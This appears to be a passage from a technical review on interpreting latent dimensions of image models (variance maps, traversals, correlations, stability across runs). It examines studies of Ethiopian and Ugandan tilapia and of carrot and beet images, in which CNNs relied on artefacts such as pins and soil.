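Reading a strip of pictures for every dimension takes time, and two people may notice different things in it. Wöber and colleagues instead condensed each dimension into a single picture, the pixel variance map. Let $z_{nl}$ be the value of dimension $l$ for image $n$, and let $\bar z_j$ be the mean of dimension $j$ over all $N$ images. For each image they built a code that is average in every respect except dimension $l$:

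$$z^{(n,l)} = \left(\bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_{l-1},\, z_{nl},\, \bar z_{l+1}, \dots\right)$$

They decoded all $N$ codes and took the variance at each pixel. If $g_p$ is the decoder's output at pixel $p$ and $\bar g_p$ the mean of its $N$ outputs there, the map is

$$V_l(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g_p\left(z^{(n,l)}\right) - \bar g_p\right)^2$$

Take three images and a pixel that decodes to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the squared differences from it are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.06. A pixel that stays at 0.5 in all three has a variance of 0 and appears blank on the map. (Some programs divide by $N-1$, which would give 0.09 for the first pixel but doesn't change which pixels stand out.)

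The map uses only values of dimension $l$ that occur in real images, so it avoids extreme shifts, though combining them with averages can still be unrealistic. It also describes the dimension only around the average image. A dimension that folds wide leaves and leaves narrow ones alone might hardly register. Lang and colleagues deal with this by starting from each image's own code. They move one dimension through up to 1,000 evenly spaced values, compute the variance at every pixel, and then average the results over the images. They also give an approximation that makes clear what such a map measures. For small steps $\delta$ along dimension $l$,

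$$\mathrm{Var}\left[g_p\right] \approx \left(\frac{\partial g_p}{\partial z_l}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

The variance is therefore the squared slope of the pixel's brightness multiplied by the spread of the steps. Wöber and colleagues use the real images' values as the steps, so if two dimensions have the same slopes, the one with more widely spread values gets a stronger map.

Squaring the slope also removes its sign, which is the method's main weakness. If a dimension moves a bright leaf to the right on dark soil, pixels along the leaf's right edge get brighter and pixels along its left edge get darker. If a dimension widens the leaf, both edges get brighter. The two variance maps show the same two bands. As with a saliency map, the marked pixels show where a dimension acts but not what it encodes. A variance map is therefore better for rejecting a dimension than for naming one.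 If all the marked pixels lie on the soil, researchers can discard the dimension without knowing how it changes the soil.

Wöber and colleagues added a significance test to replace judging by eye which faint patches count. In the plant study, they shuffled a map's values to random positions 10,000 times, smoothed the shuffled maps and the original in the same way, and kept only the pixels where fewer than one in 1,000 shuffled maps reached the original's value. This removes isolated specks, but it can keep clusters of high values on soil as easily as on leaves.

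### Looking at real images from both ends

Exemplars are real images with very low or very high values of a dimension. Using only the codes and the original images, a researcher sorts the images by one dimension and compares those at the two ends. This method doesn't use a decoder, so it doesn't blur or invent anything, and it also works for a unit in a CNN. The drawback is that two real images differ in many ways at once.

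A 2021 study of melanoma cells by Zaritsky, Jamieson and colleagues shows how badly exemplars can fail. One of its lead authors, Nevarez, reprints it in full in *Surveying the metastatic single cell state* (2022). The team filmed more than 12,000 living cells, which gave about 1.7 million pictures, and trained an autoencoder without labels to turn each picture into a code of 56 numbers. The team knew how the cancer behaved for seven tumours taken from patients and grown in mice. Three had spread to various distant organs, and four mainly to the lungs.

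A linear classifier then learned to separate the two groups from the codes. When the team tested it on each tumour after training on the others, it put all seven in the right group. It was much less reliable on single cells: given one from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about 71% of the time. The codes evidently contained something related to how the cancer spreads, but the team could not see what. They lined up cells from one tumour by the classifier's score and saw no pattern, then by the single dimension most closely tied to the score and found nothing they could interpret. *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals*, a later paper from the same line of work, attributes this to variation between cells, which completely hid the relevant difference.

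### Correlating a dimension with known measurements

If each image comes with a measurement, such as the length of the seed, a researcher can correlate it with each dimension. The correlation, a number between −1 and 1, doesn't depend on visual judgment or on the quality of the decoder. Unlike a variance map, it can suggest what a dimension encodes.

In the melanoma study, the team chose which dimension to examine by correlating each of the 56 dimensions with the classifier's score, separately for each tumour. In all seven tumours, the correlation for dimension 56 fell outside the range of all the others. The correlations didn't show what the dimension looked like in a cell.

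Correlations mislead when the measurements are related. In Toda and colleagues' barley seeds, length and width had a correlation of 0.5, so a dimension that tracked length perfectly would also correlate with width at 0.5. Someone who had measured only width might then call it "width". Lang and colleagues reduce this problem with a regression that explains each dimension by all the measurements together and pushes most of the weights to zero. The regression finds only straight-line relations, and it can't find a property that nobody measured. It also takes a lot of computation when the measurements are pixels, and for CelebA, with 12,288 values per picture, the computation exceeded their resources.

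The unmeasured property may be an artefact. The melanoma codes differed between imaging sessions because of factors such as the operator, the microscope and the preparation of the gel under the cells. *Adversarially-Regularized Mixed Effects Deep Learning (ARMED) Models Improve Interpretability, Performance, and Generalization*, which reused the data, describes the codes as strongly separated by batch. A dimension that tracks the day's lighting could therefore correlate with how the cancer spreads, just as the light at a field site can correlate with a fish's origin.

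Zaritsky and colleagues checked for this by testing the classifier on one tumour filmed on one day, after training it without that tumour or anything else filmed that day. It was right in 32 of 49 tests, and guessing would be right in about half. Each test had fewer cells than before, which partly explains the drop from seven out of seven. The result is still better than chance, so lighting on the day cannot be the whole explanation, but it is much weaker than the perfect score.

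### Shifting a dimension and measuring the result

Real cells did not reveal what dimension 56 meant, so the team used the decoder. They took the code of a real cell and moved dimension 56 step by step from 3.5 standard deviations below its mean to 3.5 above, keeping the other 55 fixed. This traversal deliberately went beyond the values found in real cells to exaggerate a subtle change. Towards the end associated with aggressive tumours, the decoded cells grew pseudopods (temporary protrusions of the cell body) and became brighter at the rim and inside. The team interpreted the brightening as stronger light scattering. They saw the same changes when they started from many other cells, and shifting each of the other dimensions did not produce this combination.

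Exaggerating the change made it visible but also took the decoder outside its training data, so the team went back to living cells to confirm it. Some cells' scores changed during filming, in one case from "low" to "high" in less than ten minutes. These cells scattered more light as their scores rose. The team could not conclusively confirm the increase in protrusions, which they thought was too subtle to see within the natural range. *Delta Marches* nevertheless names pseudopods as the defining feature, and reports that follow-up studies with mice validated the predicted behaviour of the cells. The 2021 films alone support the light-scattering reading better than the protrusion reading.

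Dimension 56 was also a convenient case because it accounted for most of the difference by itself. Three dimensions mattered for a different task, separating cells from patients' tumours from cells long grown in the laboratory. Names for individual dimensions are of limited use when a difference is spread over several, so the team had to move along all the dimensions at once, in proportion to the classifier's weights, and interpret the combined change.

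The melanoma team judged the decoded pictures by eye. The alternative is to measure the decoder's output, as Chow, Singh and colleagues (2022) did in *Predicting drug polypharmacology from cell morphology readouts using variational autoencoder latent space*. Their data came from Cell Painting, a method in which laboratories stain different parts of cells with six dyes and software measures the size, structure, texture and brightness of each part. The cells were lung cancer cells treated with more than 1,500 compounds. Chow and colleagues trained their VAEs on almost 600 of the measurements rather than on the pictures, averaged them over the cells that had received the same treatment, and compressed them to ten latent dimensions.

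To interpret dimension $l$, they set it to 3 and all others to 0, decoded the result, did the same with −3, and compared the two outputs. For measurement $i$ the difference is

$$D_l(i) = \left|\,g_i(3e_l) - g_i(-3e_l)\,\right|$$

where $e_l$ is a code with 1 in position $l$ and 0 elsewhere. Since the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the two settings lie three standard deviations from the centre. If a measurement decodes to 0.7 at one end and 0.3 at the other, its difference is 0.4. They then averaged the differences by part of the cell and by dye. In one of their models, dimension 0 had its strongest effect on measurements of the mitochondrial dye in the nucleus, and dimension 1 on measurements of the DNA dye in the cytoplasm.

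The advantage of this method is that every output already has a name, so nobody has to interpret a blurred picture. But the formula discards the direction of the change. It also compares only the two ends, so a measurement that rose in the middle and fell back again would appear unaffected. The names are also coarse. "DNA dye in the cytoplasm" identifies which columns of a table changed, but it doesn't explain the biology. Chow and colleagues think the dimensions probably encode patterns that extend beyond these categories, and they acknowledge that the measuring software may miss some of the biology in the pictures.

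The same idea would work for a model trained on pictures if researchers ran the measuring software on the decoded images. For the barley seeds, they could decode images at several points along Z2 and measure each seed's length, width and brightness. If only length changed, the name "length" would be well supported, at least within the range tested. If width grew in proportion, "size" would be a better name.

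### Names invented after the fact

With all of these methods, a person names the dimension after seeing the result, and people can find a name for almost any sequence of pictures. Lang and colleagues trained their model on handwritten digits and described one dimension as capturing the variation between 3 and 2, but they also noted that moving along it generates 2, 3 and 8. Another dimension turned a 1 into a 3 and also changed the slant of the handwriting. Each description fits the pictures it came from, but doesn't settle what the dimension should be called. On CelebA, Lang and colleagues interpreted one dimension as sex. Make-up is correlated with sex in photographs of celebrities, so a traversal that changed both would not show which one the dimension represents.

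A name for a dimension is more credible if it leads to a prediction that could fail. If Z2 stands for length, measured length in a new batch of seeds should rise with Z2 while brightness stays the same. Researchers used the films of living melanoma cells to test two proposed properties in this way, and one passed. Experiments with participants are needed to find out whether anyone other than the researcher understands a dimension.

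### Whether the names survive retraining

Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images can give different codes. The VAE's prior is the same for every dimension, so their order is arbitrary. Leaf spread might be dimension 3 in one run and dimension 11 in the next. This is called label switching, and it is harmless as long as researchers can match the dimensions across runs. The problem is more serious if the second run has no dimension for leaf spread or divides it among several.

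Fil and colleagues repeated an influential experiment with β-VAEs on simple computer-drawn shapes, which vary in known factors such as position, size and rotation. The score is the percentage of cases in which a classifier correctly identifies, from the codes, which factor the experimenter held constant. The original researchers reported 99.2%, with almost no variation. With the same type of network and β = 4, Fil and colleagues obtained a mean of 89% and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between runs. They suggest that the original score may have been higher because the original researchers discarded the worst half of their runs. With a different network, scores were often close to 100%, but the traversals usually showed only about two of five dimensions that looked well learned. A researcher who names the dimensions after training only once may therefore be describing an unusually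 good run, and a code with a high score can still look to a person as if it mixes factors.

Lang and colleagues propose training the model several times (ten in most of their experiments, five for CelebA) and matching the dimensions across runs. They first use the KL term to set aside dimensions that carry almost no information. In one run on handwritten digits, seven of fifteen dimensions had an average KL divergence of about 8, and the other eight averaged about 0.003. The run with the most informative dimensions serves as the reference. The procedure then correlates the variance map of each informative dimension in another run with each map in the reference run, pairs the two most similar, removes both and repeats until no remaining pair is similar enough. If dimension 2 of the reference correlates at 0.9 with dimension 5 of the new run and at 0.7 with dimension 1, the procedure pairs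 2 with 5, and dimension 1 can only be paired with one of the remaining reference dimensions. Finally, the procedure averages the matched maps over all runs.

Averaging the maps across runs is better than reporting a single run, but the averaged maps are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. The procedure matches dimensions by where they act, so it could pair a dimension that moves the leaf with one that widens it. It also pairs leftover dimensions at random before averaging, and an average map does not show whether a dimension recurred in nine runs or two. A count of the runs with a good match would be more informative.

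Matching is probably also harder for pictures than for tables of measurements. Lang and colleagues calculate an index from 0 to 1 that is high when different dimensions affect different features and when many features and dimensions take part. Their model scored about 0.9 on synthetic tables, but only 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.12 on faces. Low values are expected when several properties of a face, such as its angle and lighting, change the same pixels, but overlapping maps are hard to tell apart.

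The GP-LVM in the fish study avoids some of this instability because its codes start from principal components, the directions in which the pixels vary most, rather than from random numbers. A second run on the same 209 photographs should therefore give largely the same dimensions. But it would not show whether photographs of other fish from the same six lakes would also produce them, and a biologist would need to know that before treating a dimension as a trait of the species.

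## What did the fish and plant studies find?

Wöber, Tibihika and colleagues explained in a 2019 conference abstract, *Comparison of Unsupervised Learning Methods for Natural Image Processing*, why a biologist might want features learned without labels. Labels make a classifier more accurate, but they also alter the features it learns. A model trained without labels avoids this, though its features may be useless for classification. Members of the same group tested this in 2021, first on fish and then on plants, with a CNN for comparison. A 2022 follow-up left out the CNN and compared the features with the older method of measuring fish by hand.

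### Six lakes and 209 fish

The fish were Nile tilapia that local fishermen caught in six Ethiopian lakes: 40 from Ziway, 38 each from Hawassa and Tana, 36 from Chamo, 31 from Koka and 26 from Langano. The team photographed every fish from its left side with the same camera. They converted the pictures to greyscale, scaled them so that all fish had the same length, and reduced them to 224 × 224 pixels.

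Wöber and colleagues had models predict which lake each fish came from as a way to study how the populations differ in appearance. If a model can tell the lakes apart by the bodies of the fish, the populations must differ, and the features behind the predictions should show where.

Biologists usually study such differences with landmarks, which are points that a person marks by hand at fixed places on the anatomy. The team marked 14 on each fish, including the tip of the snout, the centre of the eye and the places where the fins join the body. Generalised Procrustes analysis then removed differences unrelated to shape by moving each set of points to a common centre, scaling all sets to the same size and rotating each one to fit the average shape as closely as possible. This left 28 coordinates per fish. The team aligned all 209 fish together, which is standard practice. *On Procrustes Contamination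 in Machine Learning Applications of Geometric Morphometrics* (Courtenay, 2026) criticises this practice because it lets the test specimens influence the training data. Landmarks can't pick up dirt or a pin, but they also miss any difference where nobody put a point.

The GP-LVM received the photographs without the names of the lakes and fitted them best with 100 latent dimensions. The team used only 14 of these for classification, to match the number of landmarks, and chose them in two ways. The "top" set contained the 14 dimensions with the highest relevance. The "selected" set contained the 14 with the highest relevance among those whose variance maps showed no changes in the background.

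A Gaussian process classifier and a Bayesian neural network with 20 hidden units then learned to predict the lake from either the landmarks or a set of latent dimensions. The Bayesian network averages the predictions of many plausible settings of its weights. Both classifiers can learn to reduce the influence of inputs that do not help.

The CNN worked directly on the pixels. The team trained it for 70 passes through the fish photographs, randomly rotating, shifting and mirroring the images to add variety. For all methods, they split the fish into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, until every group had been tested. They repeated this ten times, with the fish in a new random order each time. The table gives the averages.

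| Input | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Information (bits) | p-value against the weakest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | CNN | 93.3 | 2.53 | far below 0.001 |
| Top 14 dimensions | Gaussian process | 92.5 | 1.38 | far below 0.001 |
| Top 14 dimensions | Bayesian network | 91.6 | 2.12 | far below 0.001 |
| Selected 14 dimensions | Gaussian process | 72.1 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Selected 14 dimensions | Bayesian network | 74.4 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
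| Landmarks | Gaussian process | 70.7 | 1.05 | (weakest method) |
| Landmarks | Bayesian network | 75.0 | 1.66 | 0.15 |

Always guessing Ziway, the commonest lake, would be right for 19% of the fish.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores all fish that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Suppose that only classifier A is right about $a$ fish and only classifier B about $b$ fish. If the two are equally good, each of these fish is like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

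$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(a,b)} \binom{a+b}{i}\, 2^{-(a+b)}$$

For example, a lead of eight to two ($a = 8$, $b = 2$) gives a $p$ of about 0.11, so it could easily be luck.

The information column is an estimate of how much a picture tells the classifier about the lake:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k P(k|x_n)\,\log_2\frac{P(k|x_n)}{P(k)}$$

Here $P(k|x_n)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to lake $k$ for picture $n$, and $P(k)$ is the share of all fish that come from that lake. The value is zero if the classifier repeats these shares for every fish, and about 2.57 bits if it is certain about every fish. The formula doesn't include the correct lake, so the value measures how confident the classifier is, whether or not it is right. The CNN scored 2.53 bits, so it was almost certain nearly every time, although it misclassified about one fish in fifteen. The Gaussian process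 classifier, using the top 14 dimensions, made only slightly more mistakes but was much less certain.

The most informative comparison in the table is between the two sets of latent dimensions, which come from the same model and go into the same classifiers. Leaving out the background dimensions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points with the Gaussian process classifier, which classified about 151 fish correctly instead of about 193, and by 17 points with the Bayesian network. Without those dimensions, both classifiers had accuracy close to the landmark results, and neither was significantly better than the weakest of them.

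The features learned without labels therefore still contained artefacts, which only the inspection removed. The top 14 dimensions scored nearly as well as the CNN, and the study shows four that responded noticeably or strongly to the background. Wöber and colleagues concluded that technical variation that happened to correlate with the lake had raised the scores of both the CNN and the top dimensions, and that high accuracy alone doesn't justify claims about how tilapia adapt to their habitat.

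### A test for what counts as marked

The team used the same significance test on the CNN's saliency maps as on the variance maps to decide which parts of the saliency maps counted as marked. The test assumes that high values form a dense cluster in an important region, whereas under the null hypothesis they lie at random positions.

As described earlier, the test compares the smoothed map with $N = 10{,}000$ shuffled and smoothed copies. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 5 × 5 square around it. If $n(x,y)$ is the number of copies that are at least as high as the original at a given pixel, the p-value there is

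$$p(x,y) = \frac{n(x,y)}{N}$$

A pixel counts as important if $p$ is below 0.001.

A simplified example shows why this favours clusters. Suppose 5% of a map's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we take plain averages over 25-pixel squares instead of weighted ones. In the middle of a solid patch, the average is 1. A shuffled map would almost never match that, because all 25 pixels in the square would have to be 1. Around an isolated 1, the average is only 0.04, and about 72% of shuffles would reach it, because they need only one 1 somewhere in the square.

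The threshold makes the decision reproducible, but "significant" here means only that high values cluster at that spot more than they would by chance. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels involves 50,176 tests, so about 50 pixels would pass even if the high values were scattered at random. These would tend to appear as a few small specks, because smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar. A large marked patch on the background is therefore much better evidence than a speck.

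### Pins, dirt and background

The team applied relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back to the pixels, to the fish that the CNN had assigned to each lake with the highest probability. They saw no cause for concern in the LRP maps for the fish from Hawassa, Koka and Ziway. The maps for Chamo and Langano marked parts of the background, and the map for Tana marked the pin that held the specimen in place. Grad-CAM also marked background for Chamo and Langano, but the team saw no cause for concern in its map for Tana.

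In a further set of examples, chosen because they showed contamination, the maps marked dirt particles, variations in the background and pins. The maps in all the LRP examples also marked parts of the fish, so the CNN was evidently using both anatomy and artefacts. Wöber and colleagues used these pictures as illustrations and did not report how many of the 209 fish had suspect maps.

They also published variance maps for 12 of the 14 selected latent dimensions and judged that all 12 represented body form or skin markings. The most relevant dimension separated the fish of Lake Chamo from all the others, and the next two had distinctive values for the fish of Lakes Koka and Tana.

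### Where the fish differ

To find out which parts of the body distinguish fish from different lakes, the team looked at the weight of each input in each classifier over the ten repetitions. They trusted a result only if it appeared in both the Gaussian process classifier and the Bayesian network. Among the landmarks, the tip of the snout, the rear end of the mouth and the two ends of the dorsal fin ranked near the top by weight in both, which suggests that the snout and the back differ most.

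The researchers averaged the variance maps of the latent dimensions that ranked first, weighting each map by how often its dimension did so, and repeated this for second place. For both classifiers, the front part of the back ranked first. The belly, the rear part of the back and, to some extent, the tail fin ranked second.

Both analyses therefore found differences at the front of the back. Only the landmarks showed one at the snout, and only the latent dimensions showed them at the belly and tail fin. Landmarks record only position, so differences between them are differences in shape. The latent dimensions show differences in brightness, which at the front of the back could mean a higher back or a darker marking.

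Wöber and colleagues concluded that the tilapia of these lakes have population-specific body types, probably in response to their environment, though some of the differences may have developed as individual fish grew up under different conditions. Their statistical evidence is that every method did significantly better than always guessing Ziway. Because of the artefacts, this argument has to rest on the landmarks and the selected dimensions, which scored 71% to 75%, still far above the 19% for always guessing Ziway.

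The team described the CNN's advantage over landmarks as "aided by artifacts which have no biological interpretation", and the selected GP-LVM dimensions as more interpretable. They advised biologists to look for agreement between several methods instead of trusting one, and to keep differences in orientation, pins and background as small as possible when taking photographs. They added that inspecting the latent dimensions takes much less time than placing landmarks on every picture.

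### Carrots and beets

In the plant study, published eight months later, Wöber and colleagues selected dimensions by statistical rules instead of by eye and added an autoencoder as a second unsupervised model. They used 700 carrot images and 331 beet images from field trials of mobile robots, with background pictures included in both counts. They chose these crops because the finely divided carrot leaf is more complex than the simple beet leaf.

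For both crops, the GP-LVM fitted best with 150 latent dimensions, the largest number the team tried. The team attributed this to how greatly the soil and other plants varied in the pictures. They then sorted the dimensions by relevance and cut off the list where the difference in relevance between consecutive dimensions first fell below the median. This left 43 dimensions for carrot and 25 for beet.

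The last step was Spearman's rank correlation test, which checks whether a dimension tends to be higher for plants than for background, or the reverse. The team kept dimensions with a p-value below 0.1, which left 14 and 11. (One sentence in the results mistakenly gives the cutoff as above 0.1.) This threshold is lenient because a dimension unrelated to the label has a one-in-ten chance of passing. Of the 43 carrot dimensions, about four would have passed even if none were related to the label.

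The autoencoder's encoder was VGG16, the same network as the CNN classifier, starting from the ImageNet weights. Its decoder was a mirrored version of VGG16. The team tried codes of 10, 20, 50, 75 and 100 numbers, trained each version ten times and kept the one with the smallest reconstruction error. The best codes had 20 numbers for carrot and 10 for beet, while results for the longer codes varied widely from run to run. The correlation test reduced the best codes to 13 numbers for carrot and 7 for beet.

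A support vector machine then separated plants from background using the remaining dimensions. The team divided the pictures into five groups instead of ten and again repeated the whole procedure ten times. The error counts in the table are calculated from the average accuracies.

| Crop | Model | Dimensions fitted | Dimensions kept | Accuracy (%) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | CNN | – | – | 98.24 | 12 of 700 |
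| Carrot | GP-LVM | 150 | 14 | 92.08 | 55 of 700 |
| Carrot | Autoencoder | 20 | 13 | 92.38 | 53 of 700 |
| Beet | CNN | – | – | 96.10 | 13 of 331 |
| Beet | GP-LVM | 150 | 11 | 94.31 | 19 of 331 |
| Beet | Autoencoder | 10 | 7 | 93.28 | 22 of 331 |

The CNN had the highest accuracy for both crops, and its predictions were the most certain. According to the abstract, the discussion and a figure caption, its lead in accuracy was statistically significant for carrot but not for beet. One sentence in the results section states the opposite, but the error counts show that it must be a mistake. For carrot, the CNN made 12 errors and the GP-LVM pipeline made 55. McNemar's test then gives a p-value far below 0.001 even if the two never failed on the same picture, the case that gives the highest p-value. For beet, the gaps of six and nine errors are small enough to be due to chance.

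Wöber and colleagues suspected that the CNN did better on carrot because its architecture suits images and the leaf is complex. They also thought part of its accuracy might come from cues that are merely correlated with the label.

### What the plant maps showed

The evidence for such cues is weaker than in the fish study, but this time the team counted the cases. They made a relevance map for every plant in the test pictures from the CNN's best run. For most plants, the maps marked the leaves and their arrangement. In 2 of 66 carrot pictures and 1 of 46 beet pictures, they marked parts of neighboring plants. The CNN had classified all three pictures correctly.

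The team acknowledged that three is a low number but still took it as a sign that the network had learned a faulty description of the plants. They concluded that CNNs can base their decisions on regions without biological information. They used a looser p-value threshold for the CNN's maps (0.005) than for the latent dimensions (0.001). This makes stray marks more likely, although at 64 × 64 pixels only about 20 pixels per map would pass by chance.

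Some latent dimensions also picked up background. In the GP-LVM's variance maps, some dimensions covered large areas of the picture, and the team traced these to soil, which varies a lot between photographs. The autoencoder's maps followed the structure of the leaves more closely and showed little background. All of these dimensions had passed the correlation test and were used in the classifier.

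This differs clearly from the fish study, which discarded any dimension that responded to the background. The reason was that "background" was now one of the two classes, and a model that has to recognise pictures of soil may legitimately use the soil. Wöber and colleagues even credited the GP-LVM with identifying important background information. But the correlation test could not show whether the soil information was useful or misleading.

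The main argument for the unsupervised models in this study is therefore that the team could display every dimension before the classifier used it. The team writes that "we can be sure" that the unsupervised models use no features "that cannot be explained".

They recommended the approach as an alternative to deep learning when explanation matters more than accuracy, and advised biologists to use CNNs with care. They also acknowledged that their method can only classify whole pictures, not outline a plant within one, and that the design of the autoencoder was arbitrary.

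### The 2022 follow-up

In *Investigating Shape Variation Using Generalized Procrustes Analysis and Machine Learning*, Wöber, Mehnen and colleagues (2022) tested how well the latent dimensions reflect populations when no classifier learns from the labels, which neither 2021 study had done. They reused the 209 Ethiopian tilapia and added 462 from 19 locations in Uganda. They compared landmarks with a GP-LVM and an autoencoder, and left out the CNN because its features depend on the labels.

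The team again removed unsuitable dimensions by hand. For the Ethiopian fish, the GP-LVM now had 125 dimensions, and the team kept 26 after discarding those that were noisy or showed pins and other mounting material. They kept 23 of the autoencoder's 25. For the Ugandan fish, they kept 22 of the GP-LVM's 50 dimensions and 46 of the autoencoder's 100.

They then sorted the fish into clusters without using the locations. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters, they did this with many different numbers and combined the results into a probability that each pair of fish belonged together. Afterwards, they compared these probabilities within and between locations. A location counted as distinct if its fish were clearly more likely to belong with each other than with fish from elsewhere. The table shows how many locations counted as distinct.

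| Features | Ethiopia (6 lakes) | Uganda (19 locations) | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 3 | 1 | 4 (16%) |
| GP-LVM | 4 | 11 | 15 (60%) |
| Autoencoder | 6 | 14 | 20 (80%) |

By this measure, the learned features contain far more information about where a fish came from than the landmarks do, even though the models never received the locations. Wöber and colleagues concluded that the models had come close to the true populations.

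Genetic studies allow a rough check on whether the locations are true populations. Tesfaye, Curto and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic diversity of Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus) populations in Ethiopia*, compared 37 stretches of DNA in tilapia from 16 Ethiopian waters, including all six lakes. They measured genetic difference with $F_{ST}$, which is 0 if two populations have the same mix of gene variants and approaches 1 as they become completely different. $F_{ST}$ was 0.42 to 0.52 between Lake Tana and the other five lakes, but only 0.02 to 0.04 between Hawassa, Langano and Ziway, which are connected.

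The landmarks had picked out these three lakes, whose fish are almost the same genetically, and missed Tana. The GP-LVM and the autoencoder both picked out Tana, which is evidence in favor of the learned features. But the autoencoder also separated the other three lakes. Fish with similar genes can grow differently in different waters, so this may be a real difference in their bodies. It may also come from something in the photographs that the inspection missed.

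In Uganda, the genetic evidence agrees better with the landmark analysis than with the learned models. Tibihika, Curto and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular genetic diversity and differentiation of Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus, L. 1758)*, found that the most divergent tilapia in the country live in Sango Bay on Lake Victoria, possibly because they have interbred with native species. Sango Bay was also the only Ugandan location that stood out in the landmark analysis, but neither learned model distinguished it. Genetic differences need not match differences in body form, so these cases cannot settle which method is right, but they do show that a method that distinguishes more locations doesn't necessarily describe the populations better.

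The follow-up was also more cautious about interpretability than the 2021 studies. Wöber and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the models "still have limited biological explainability", and they judged landmarks better in this respect. The autoencoder separated the most locations, but its variance maps were noisy and harder to read than those of the GP-LVM. The team suggested that the autoencoder's dimensions may depend on each other. If so, changing one dimension while holding the rest at their average would not show what it encodes, and the real reasons for the autoencoder's performance might still be unknown. They recommended further work on the GP-LVM, with existing biological knowledge built into the model.

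## Was the comparison fair?

In the fish study, Wöber and colleagues compared a careful, transparent analysis with what they called "a naïve analysis with CNNs". They removed the artefacts they found in the latent code, but when saliency maps of the CNN highlighted pins and dirt, they left the CNN unchanged. The outcome is a good reason to inspect features before trusting them. In the later plant study, Wöber and colleagues made the broader claim that the earlier work had overcome the Clever Hans problem, and they recommended unsupervised learning for biological applications, although they also noted that the fish features were interpretable because they had been selected manually.

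The broader claim would follow only if the two kinds of model differed solely in whether they learned from labels. In both studies, they differed in several other ways, some of which favoured the CNN.

### Cleaning one model and not the other

Before the cleaning, the latent code also used artefacts and was about as accurate as the CNN. The later gap of about 20 points is therefore between cleaned and uncleaned features. The comparison lacked a CNN trained and tested on photographs with everything outside the fish painted a uniform grey. If that CNN had scored about 73%, its whole advantage would have come from the background. A score of 90% would have given biologists a supervised classifier that used almost nothing but the fish and was far more accurate than the cleaned code.

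Wöber and colleagues could answer that accuracy was never their goal, since they wrote that they were interested only in whether and where the fish of different lakes differ, not in the predictions as such. The GP-LVM also made cleaning easy, because a person can look at one map per dimension and remove the bad dimensions without editing any photograph. A CNN trained end to end has no such list of dimensions to check. Masking also has problems. A mask that follows the outline of the fish leaves in any pin that lies across the body, and if someone drew the masks more loosely for one lake than for another, the extra margin would become a new artefact.

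These are good reasons to choose the GP-LVM for that set of photographs, but they don't show that features learned from labels were worse, because nobody tried to clean those features.

### Anatomy lost with the artefacts

The drop in accuracy is also an uncertain measure of how much the artefacts had contributed. Suppose that the fish from one lake have deep bodies and that the team happened to photograph them on a dark surface. Let $b$ be body depth and $g$ the darkness of the background, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a positive correlation $r$. Their principal components are

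$$u = \frac{b+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with variances $1+r$ and $1-r$. Since $b = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, the first component carries a share of $(1+r)/2$ of the variation in body depth. For $r = 0.8$, that is 90%. A person who looks at the map for $u$ will see the background change and discard it, and nine-tenths of the variation in body depth goes with it. The map for $v$ shows the background as well, so a strict rule would remove the rest.

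The GP-LVM for the fish started from principal components, so it may well mix body and background in this way wherever the two varied together, although training then changes the codes.

The limit of 14 dimensions may have lowered the score further. It excluded any clean latent dimensions that ranked below the first 14, and it gave the classifier half as many numbers as the landmark classifiers received.

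The cleaned code scored about the same as the landmarks, which can't register a pin. This is the best evidence that the lost accuracy came mainly from artefacts. But two methods can both reach 73% using different information, and each may be missing real differences. Refitting the GP-LVM to masked photographs would help to show what the cleaning removed. A score still near 73% would mean that it had removed little except artefacts, while a score near 90% would mean that it had also removed a good deal of anatomy.

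### Labels and pretraining

The plant autoencoder was only partly unsupervised. Its encoder started from VGG16 weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Wöber and colleagues then trained the autoencoder to reconstruct plant pictures, but they had only a few hundred per crop, so much of what the encoder responded to may still have been learned from the ImageNet labels.

The autoencoder's pretraining on ImageNet matters less for accuracy than one might expect. ImageNet labels don't indicate which class each field picture belongs to, and the GP-LVM, which used no pretrained network, was about as accurate as the autoencoder on both crops. Pretraining may matter more for interpretability. The autoencoder's maps followed the leaves more closely than the GP-LVM's, but we can't tell from the study whether that came from learning without labels or from filters pretrained on labelled photographs.

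In the fish study, the CNN had the advantage of pretraining, which the GP-LVM lacked. The CNN also trained on copies of the photographs that the software had shifted by up to a fifth of their width or height, filling the gap by repeating the pixels at the border. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the largest shift leaves a strip of about 45 pixels, presumably filled with stretched background. Such borders can affect what a CNN learns, as in the case described earlier of a CNN that learned to recognise aeroplanes by their padding. It is unknown whether they had an effect here, but they are one reason why this CNN might have learned more about the background than the original photographs required.

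### Test images that took part in the fitting

A fair test uses images that played no part in building the model. The plant study probably broke this rule by using all the pictures and their labels to select the latent dimensions that correlated with the label. The paper doesn't state this, but it reports only one number of selected dimensions for each crop and model, such as 14 GP-LVM dimensions for carrot. Ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation produce 50 different training sets per crop, and the number would almost certainly have varied if the team had selected dimensions separately in each.

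The selection probably had little effect on accuracy. With 700 pictures, a correlation of only about 0.06 is enough to pass the test at $p < 0.1$, so a dimension that passes by luck has almost no relation to the label and can't help much. Any bias would also have raised the scores of the latent-variable models, which still scored lower. The selection also matters for interpretability, because it used labels to decide which features the classifier received, so the pipeline as a whole was not free of labels.

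In the fish study, Wöber and colleagues fitted the GP-LVM once, to all 209 photographs, before dividing the fish into training and test groups. The CNN had to classify fish it had never processed, while the other classifiers received codes from the GP-LVM, which had already been fitted to the test photographs, though without the names of the lakes.

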